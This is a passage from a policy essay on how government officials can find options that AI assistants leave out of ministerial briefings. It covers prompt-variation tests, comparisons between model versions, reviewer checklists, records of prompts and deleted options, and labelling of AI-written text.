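If a rent cap appears in nine of the 20 drafts for one minister and two for another, chance is an unlikely explanation, whereas a split of seven and five could easily be chance. Some differences are legitimate, such as those that reflect a minister's promises. The drafts cost very little, and the counting might take half an hour.

Changing the problem statement is likely to reveal more missing options, because it can bring different feasible ones into view. This is particularly useful when the request already assumes a cause. Germany's federal guidelines of March 2025 give an example (*Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, now on the website of the digital ministry, BMDS). If an official asks how many Berlin homes were empty in 2022 and why the national limit on rents is to blame, a model may supply reasons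 even if the limit is not to blame. Asking only why the homes were empty leaves room for other causes, and so for other remedies.

Several bodies already recommend trying more than one prompt. Under the German guidelines, officials should try different wordings and see how the answers change. AlgorithmWatch found similar advice in a guide from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge. When the school announced the guide, it advised officials to treat models as assistants that "inform, not determine, decisions" (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025).

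In September 2026, new British government guidance told civil servants to use as few prompts as possible and to choose smaller models, to save energy and money. About a week later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had it changed because it didn't reflect the government's ambition to use more AI, according to Koopman (2026), in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*. The new version puts more emphasis on responsible use and on checking for inaccuracy, bias and unfairness. The advice about smaller models may have done little harm to the range of options, since researchers have found that larger models tend to give less varied answers. The limit on prompts was the bigger problem, because an official who followed it would never run a swap test.

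Changing the prompt can show that a list is unstable, but none of these tests can reveal an option that the model never suggests, whatever the wording. A list that stays the same across prompts may therefore still be incomplete.

### Following a model from one version to the next

When a supplier updates a model, options can disappear from briefings across a whole government without any official changing a prompt. One way to detect this is to ask the old and new versions the same questions many times and compare how often each type of solution comes up, as Peter and colleagues did with base and post-trained models.

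Peter and colleagues' full method would be too much work for most departments. The answers they collected contained 95,568 different key terms. They grouped a sample of 12,000 with software, corrected the groups by hand and used the result to classify the rest automatically. On a test set, this put 89% of terms in the right topic. They also needed base models for their main comparison, and suppliers of commercial assistants don't usually release those.

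A government could run a much smaller test. A central team might write 20 typical ministerial requests and put each one to both versions of the model 50 times, producing 1,000 answers per version. The requests should ask for lists of options, because briefings contain such lists. The team would then count how often each option or type of option appeared and warn departments about large falls. One team could do this for every department that uses the model.

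Fifty answers per request is enough to catch a large change but not a small one. An option that appears in 5% of answers has an 8% chance of being absent from all 50. With 100 answers, the chance falls below 1%.

This method shows what has changed between two versions, so it can't reveal an option that both leave out. Comparing different suppliers' models would help a little. In a footnote, the German guidelines allow departments to run several AI systems side by side, partly because this can expose errors and distortions in any one of them. The team would still need people to identify options that no model had suggested.

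### What a human reviewer is supposed to do

Most official guidance relies on a person to catch the assistant's mistakes, which officials often call having a "human in the loop". The UK Government (2025) made "meaningful human control at the right stages" one of ten principles in its AI Playbook. Under the playbook, people must validate any high-risk decision that AI influences, and departments need a plan for stepping in. The German guidelines tell officials to check that the facts and sources are correct, look for bias and make sure they know enough about the subject to question the answer.

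AlgorithmWatch objects that rules requiring a human in the loop rarely explain what that person has to do. Someone who skims a draft and approves it is technically in the loop. The British rules assume that a reviewer can tell which parts came from the AI, while the German ones let each authority decide where it can use AI without making decisions untraceable. AlgorithmWatch found documents from the European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice similarly vague. It was more hopeful about Switzerland, where the federal AI competence centre requires officials to be able to justify any decision based on an AI tool's results, though AlgorithmWatch still wanted to know how they would do so.

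This criticism applies with particular force to missing options, which a check of facts and sources won't reveal.

Loi and colleagues turned the criticism into three principles:

1. Treat each answer as a draft that contains choices you didn't make and content you didn't research.
2. Make sure you can show how you challenged or accepted those choices.
3. Treat the use of chatbots as something the whole team learns from, by recording experiences and discussing them.

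They then set out seven steps. First, officials ask whether the chatbot could affect their goal, the interests they notice, their view of causes, the solutions they consider or the reasons they give. If it could, the team names one person to be responsible for using the chatbot and another to review that use. Both learn about the risks. The responsible person then questions the answers, for instance by varying the prompt or asking a human expert, and keeps notes. The reviewer checks the notes, and the work goes back if nobody challenged the answers properly. Finally, the team meets briefly to discuss what went wrong and what helped.

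Naming one reviewer to look for missing options may be the best idea for briefings. Many people read a submission during clearance, and Loi and colleagues warn that when several people review something, each may assume that another will spot the problem. A finance official checks the money and a lawyer checks the law, so looking for missing options could easily be nobody's job. Loi and colleagues also want the review to happen even when time is short, which is when a busy department would be most tempted to skip it.

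Even so, a careful reviewer could follow all seven steps and miss the rule on discharging people to the street. The steps make it more likely that someone will look for other options, and one of the examples is to use sources other than AI, but none of them tests whether the list is complete. A department could add the checklist of types and a list written in advance.

Across a department, similar answers from a chatbot can be mistaken for a consensus. To check for this, Loi and colleagues also suggest comparing everyone's prompts for common assumptions and trying a different temperature, the setting that controls how far a model strays from its most likely answer. These checks require looking at several briefings together.

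### Keeping the long list

All of this is easier if the drafter keeps a record. Loi and colleagues want a reviewer to see at least the prompts, a summary of how the official challenged the answers and the changes that resulted. For a list of options, the long list and a reason for each deletion would be more useful still. In the homelessness example, part of the record might read:

- Asked Copilot three times, once without the minister's name. Twelve options in all.
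- Rent cap: dropped. The minister ruled it out in March.
- Office conversions: dropped. Too few homes for the cost.
- Rule on discharges: dropped. Would need the justice ministry, which we haven't asked.

A permanent secretary could read this record in a minute and would probably pause at the last line. The first two deletions have reasons that someone could check or dispute, but the third happened only because nobody made a phone call. Without the record, the minister would see none of the deletions and could not tell that the third was different.

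Writing these notes while drafting takes perhaps ten minutes. Reconstructing them a month later would take much longer, and the reasons given might not be the real ones. The record still leaves out any option that nobody thought of.

Some governments already ask for part of this. The Scottish Government's *Using large language models (LLMs)* tells staff who write content for public services to keep a record of their prompts and outputs. Such records would be more useful for confidential advice to ministers, because the public can already see the content this guidance covers.

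Germany shows how few records of AI use may survive without such a rule. In June 2026 *Die Zeit* reported that AI had written at least one of minister Karsten Wildberger's speeches in full. Members of the Left party asked which prompts his ministry had used, what it had put on file, and whether the files showed how far it had relied on AI. The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) replied that prompts and the extent of AI use are usually interim results of internal work, and that it had no further information. When the members also asked which ministries use AI to write internal documents, including *Vorlagen*, the German counterpart of submissions, and whether they mark them, the government referred them to its other answers.

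### Would a label help?

A label is the simplest form of disclosure. Under Germany's federal guidelines, officials should label AI-written text that nobody has checked, but a label is generally unnecessary once someone has checked and edited the text well enough. A *Vorlage* that began as a chatbot's list could therefore reach the minister without any sign that AI was used. The guidelines do recommend that officials be open with colleagues and superiors about using AI, and they let each authority decide whether it needs stricter rules. Some authorities have such rules. Labelling is a central part of the finance ministry's instructions to staff, for example, according to an annex to the government's answer.

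Central departments in Britain must publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. From this the public can learn that a department has an AI assistant, but not whether the assistant supplied the options in a particular submission. When a member of the House of Lords asked in March 2026 what guidance covered drafting policy advice with generative AI, the minister pointed to general guidance, training and the AI Knowledge Hub, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

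Dennen and Chernbumroong, who work on the British trade department's assistant, say that clear labels and citations that lead to the right page of a document help earn users' trust. The citations make it easier to check what a draft contains, but a draft has no citations for the options it omits.

AlgorithmWatch argues that an AI label isn't a safeguard if its only purpose is to make readers aware. That seems right, especially since telling readers that AI wrote a text made little difference in IFPRI's experiment. A more specific note, such as "Copilot suggested all four options, and we did not look for others", would give a minister a good reason to send the paper back. Few officials would want to write that sentence, so having to write it might make them look for other options first.

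### Overload, token options and candour

Checking an option list doesn't have to make it longer, which matters because ministers are already overloaded. The check might replace a weak option with a better one, or show that the original four were fine. The minister could also see the rejected options in a short note. Eight options at 15 words each would take 120 words, about a quarter of a page.

The burden on officials is harder to dismiss. AlgorithmWatch expects people to complain that safeguards add work and slow things down, and replies that such friction is an essential part of democracy. That reply is convincing for a decision to build a railway, but less so for the many routine approvals a minister gives each month. Departments could check every major submission and only a sample of the others.

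Suppose a department sends its ministers 1,000 submissions a year and picks 50 at random to check. Before reading each one, a reviewer lists the options that would answer the original question, then compares that list with the submission's. At an hour and a half per submission, this takes one person about two weeks. If 10 of the 50 lack an option that the minister's office would have wanted, the share of all the year's submissions with such a gap is probably between 11% and 33%. The review would come too late for most of those decisions, but it could reveal a pattern, such as an AI assistant rarely suggesting regulation, which the department could then correct in the next year's briefings.

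Checks also encourage token options. If reviewers count the types of option, a drafter can satisfy them with an information campaign that nobody intends to run, which an AI assistant can write up in seconds. Reviewers could look for this by reading a year's submissions together. If the same campaign appears in 30 of them and the drafters reject it in similar words each time, it was probably included only to pass the check. Dated prompts would also help by showing whether the drafter asked for alternatives before or after writing the recommendation.

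Keeping records of prompts may make advice less candid. An official who expects to see a prompt in a newspaper may not ask an assistant for the strongest arguments against the minister's plan, although that is one of the best ways to find other options. Some would use their own phones instead, leaving the department with no record. The fear has some basis, since *New Scientist* obtained Peter Kyle's prompts. British law lets departments withhold information about how they are forming a policy only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it, so officials can't be certain that a prompt will stay private.

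Keeping fewer records could solve part of this problem. The long list and the reasons for deletions are the most useful parts of the record, and they resemble what officials have always written in submissions. A department could keep those permanently and delete the full conversations after a few months, once reviewers had taken their sample. Journalists and historians would lose the exact prompts and, unless the drafter had noted the source of each option, the best evidence of whether it came from the official or the assistant.
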